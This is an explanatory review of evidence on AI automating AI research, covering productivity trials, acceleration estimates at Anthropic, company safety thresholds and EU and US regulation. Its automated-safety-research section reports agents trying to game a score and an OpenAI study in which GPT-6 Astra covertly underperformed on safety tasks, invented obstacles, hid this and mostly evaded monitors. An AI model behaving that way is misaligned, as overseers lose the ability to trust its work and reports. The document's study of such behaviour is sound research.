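Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the answers by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models reused existing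 ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This weakness matters most for the feedback loop and supports Salvaggio's objection about judging improvements. However, Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation that studies AI rather than building it. A model can also fall short of an employee and still save the employee a lot of time.

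### Do AI tools speed developers up?

METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools for software development in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on those projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, most of which were about two hours long. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. For tasks done with AI, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

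The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest. They also knew their projects extremely well and held the code to high standards, so the AI had less to contribute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of about an hour, so the trial showed that an AI system's test scores may be a poor guide to its usefulness. It also showed that developers can report that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

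The 19% figure no longer describes current tools. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models do speed developers up. Developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, although neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, not wanting to do them without AI. Many also ran several agents at once, which made time per task a poor measure of output. METR now considers this type of trial unreliable and is looking for other methods. Researchers therefore have mostly weaker evidence on the tools of late 2026 than the good experimental evidence they have on those of early 2025.

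### AI systems that have improved AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a clear case of AI making AI development more efficient. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round of prompts. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the system made an important calculation in the training of Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, and found a way of scheduling jobs that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it sped up the training of successors to the models it uses. But a 1% cut in training time only makes the next model slightly faster to train and doesn't provide better ideas for the one after that. The paper describes the gains as moderate and the feedback as taking months.

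The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI and its academic partners described in *Nature* in March 2026, generates research ideas, writes and runs experiments, and writes up the results. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed. Workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference does, and the successful paper reported a method that had not worked. Although the system's research was about AI, it did not produce a better version of the system.

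The company Weco came closer to a closed loop with AIDE². Weco's original agent, AIDE, does machine learning work by searching through many versions of a program and building on the best ones. AIDE² improved a research agent over eight days, which is one turn of the loop. An agent that is better at machine learning problems isn't necessarily better at designing research agents. Testing that requires checking whether the new agent improves research agents better than its predecessor did. Gains from better instructions and search methods around a fixed language model may also run out sooner than gains from training a new model.

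In all three cases, people chose the goal and how to measure success. None shows an improved system going on to make larger improvements, which acceleration (r above 1) requires.

### Automated safety research

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI agents had beaten its own researchers on weak-to-strong supervision, an AI safety problem in which a weaker model's flawed answers are used to train a stronger one. The problem stands in for people trying to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in another five days at a cost of about $18,000.

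The agents had an exact score to aim at, and some tried to game it. Their best method carried over only partly to other kinds of task and produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Most safety problems lack such a score, and Anthropic picked this one because it was unusually well suited to automation.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) raises a separate concern, that models may hold back on research they are able to do. After staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and did not disclose that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.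 Astra's lower performance was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and it could be measured only because the tasks came in matched pairs. Real research has no such pairs, so if a system quietly does poor work on an unsolved safety problem, the result looks the same as an honest failure on a hard problem. This weakens the hope that automated safety research will keep pace with automated capabilities research, even if AI systems are equally good at both.

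### What experts expect

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea of automated AI research in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He extrapolated the trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each growing about threefold a year, and added the gains from turning chatbots into agents. He concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that millions of copies could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. The trends have largely continued, but his argument also depends on them producing good research judgement, the area in which AI systems have shown the least progress in tests.

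*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned similar reasoning into a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates coding early in 2027, then research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind it, based the dates on extrapolated time horizons, a separate estimate of the time needed to get from success on RE-Bench to real research ability, role-playing exercises, and comments from around a hundred people. The authors thought 2027 was a likely year, though several of them expected a later date on average.

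The physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of the method in June 2025. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. The curve therefore reaches infinity in a finite time, as in the growth models with shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens in 45 months, almost regardless of the starting horizon. The forecast thus depended heavily on an assumption that had little evidence behind it. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and later replaced the model.

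Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts describe a kind of work that hardly exists inside AI companies. He converted benchmark scores into a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that OpenAI measured on its own staff's tasks. The ratio partly reflects his conversion, since METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, and some of the staff tasks may have been impossible to complete as requested. But neither point easily explains a gap this large, and the gap is consistent with the weak results on poorly specified work.

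In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. All the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab, so the new forecasts depend heavily on whether that estimate is right.

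In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding assistants to gradually become autonomous developers, but the researchers disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the best coding and research systems for their own use.

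The sample leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to talk, and the interviewers found seven of them through published work on the subject and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The company researchers know more about what unreleased systems can do, but they also have a stake in the technology's importance. In four interviews, participants measured progress by the length of the tasks AI systems could complete, which was then one or two hours for software, and looked ahead to research projects of 40 hours or more. A year later, GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours on METR's tasks, though most of those tasks still have answers that someone can check.

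## What AI companies' internal records show, and the rules that depend on them

The leading AI companies intend to automate AI research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a business plan built on "closing the loop" and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Much of the evidence of the companies' progress is internal, because they use new models in-house first and only they know how much compute, staff time and AI labour went into each advance.

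### Why automation figures don't measure acceleration

Anthropic has published a figure for R&D work as well as the 80% figure for code. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI and Google describe their own AI use without comparable figures. OpenAI reports AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

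High shares like these can occur with only modest gains in speed. Suppose a researcher spends half of a project writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before, so it moves about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI writes all the code instantly, the project moves only twice as fast.

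Counting output can overstate gains in productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks productivity almost certainly rose by less. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to this for four years, so it did not gain four years of research.

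Staff estimates of productivity are closer to what matters but harder to trust. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test, which is whether the company would be just as well off if its staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought that very unlikely. Developers in an early METR trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is another reason to doubt staff estimates.

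### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration directly for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

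METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

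With models from all developers included, it falls to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's unreleased models also make a large difference. They don't fit the view that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept improving at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for that view.

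METR tentatively judges that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the first part, in late 2025. AI systems cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by themselves, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

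Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, so readers can examine the benchmark trend but have to rely on METR for the 80% figure. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

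### What a doubling would imply

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the required speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using only METR's public findings. Progress comes from better software and larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software improvements need both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of software progress varies with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as effective. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to about tenfold.

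Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which roughly matches Cotra's estimate. The match is weak support because the self-reports are unreliable and Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. When a company's researchers suddenly have more ideas to test, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In the equation he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If labour and compute grow at the same rate, compute accounts for almost half of the speed-up, and he concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use compute too.

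A software intelligence explosion has to happen on existing chips, so it is essential to distinguish acceleration that came directly from AI from acceleration that came from extra compute. This holds even if AI was the reason Anthropic bought the compute and, in that sense, still caused the acceleration.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks a doubling driven by research labour rules out the strictest theories of compute bottlenecks, but that compute could still become the constraint later. If Tadepalli is right about the extra compute, the doubling rules out less than Davidson thinks.

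It is unclear whether other companies are accelerating as much as Anthropic. METR's lower figure for all developers may mean that they are not, but METR's own two explanations could also account for it. Outsiders mostly see only the models that other companies release, and at Anthropic the unreleased models made the acceleration clear. Settling the question would require the same measurements from each company, including how much compute goes to experiments. Chan and colleagues find that companies' voluntary reporting of such figures is incomplete and uneven.

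### Thresholds in the companies' own policies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both tie precautions to AI R&D automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy. The OpenAI entries below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | How a company crosses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | A model could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Monitoring of critical development work, security research, systematic alignment assessments, risk reports with external review |
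| Anthropic, acceleration | The company observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, with automation a plausible and substantial cause and further acceleration likely | The same |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, relative to 2024 | Security controls that meet the company's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

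OpenAI's upper threshold is a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's is a doubling. A company moving at the pace METR estimates could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from the point at which OpenAI promises to stop.

Anthropic's "eyes on everything" monitoring plan involves recording critical development activity and using AI to look for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

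Judging whether a company has crossed such a line depends on the company's own records. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated R&D. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating R&D was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

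The August risk report shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, and that Anthropic found it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the private indicators.

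METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. In November, drawing on METR's autumn findings, Cotra judged that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

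Anthropic soon reached the same conclusion in a different way. In its prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

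Acting on expectations makes sense, because faster research shows up in a benchmark trend only after the research is done. But relying on expectations makes the decision harder to check, because the forecasts are part of the redacted evidence. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause could protect the public from misuse, but it does not by itself slow the feedback loop, which depends on the company's internal use of its models. A long pause would also widen the gap between the models the company can use and those outsiders can test.

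### Where the EU's Code of Practice covers R&D automation

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories always to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

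The Code mentions AI R&D automation in two places, but not as one of the four risks. An appendix lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the model capabilities that can lead to systemic risk, and signatories have to consider that list when they look for risks beyond the four. The definition of loss of control also mentions models that autonomously create or improve AI models or systems.

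A signatory must therefore assess R&D automation as a possible cause of losing control. It has to test the model, work out how harm could come about, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. It must then compare the result with risk tiers it defined in advance, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The framework that defines these tiers must also include an estimate of when the company's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The Code also requires safety and security measures, reports to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluators.

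The Code does not limit the pace of research or prescribe a standard way to measure it. Under the Code's definition, a company that gets far ahead of its rivals poses no loss-of-control risk if it keeps its AI systems under firm control. The Code covers the dangers of an overwhelmed society and eroded checks on power only if the signatory identifies them as systemic risks.

### The gap on internal use

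Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its recitals exclude a company's own model when the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that builds a company's next product is arguably essential to that product, but the Act doesn't settle the question. The Code partly closes the gap for models that will be released to customers, because signatories begin their assessment during development. But a model that a company keeps for its own researchers may never come under these rules.

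California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more explicitly. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company can comply without reporting how much of its research AI does or how fast its models are improving.

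New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal R&D inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

### Proposals for reporting, audits and limits

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports from frontier AI companies. The reports would cover the share of research contributions that AI produces, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and incidents involving internal systems. They would also show how companies divide R&D spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. That breakdown would provide direct evidence on the dispute between METR and Tadepalli and improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort.

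With reports alone, governments would depend on what companies choose to measure and how they describe it. The paper suggests that independent evaluators test systems before internal deployment, or that auditors work inside the companies, like the American nuclear regulator's resident inspectors at power plants. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus accepts embedded evaluators but doesn't commit the company to slowing down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also wants Congress to subpoena the company and obtain METR's full report. Giving regulators confidential access would address Anthropic's objection that publication helps competitors, provided the regulators can keep the material secure.

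The strongest measures would constrain the research itself. Governments could require robust monitoring before a company expands automated R&D, limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular workloads in data centres. They could also require companies to run some automated research on isolated networks. Tadepalli argues that his analysis favours limits on R&D compute, because he thinks compute explains much of the acceleration. If research labour can replace experiments more easily than he assumes, these limits would be less effective.

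Governments could abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed rule that lets a government slow every company except one it favours, which would produce the concentration of power the rule was supposed to prevent. Slowing AI progress could also delay medical cures. Both objections apply much more to limits on research than to reporting, and governments would need the reports anyway to judge whether a limit did more good than harm. But Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments that wait for good data before designing any limits may not have them ready when they are needed.
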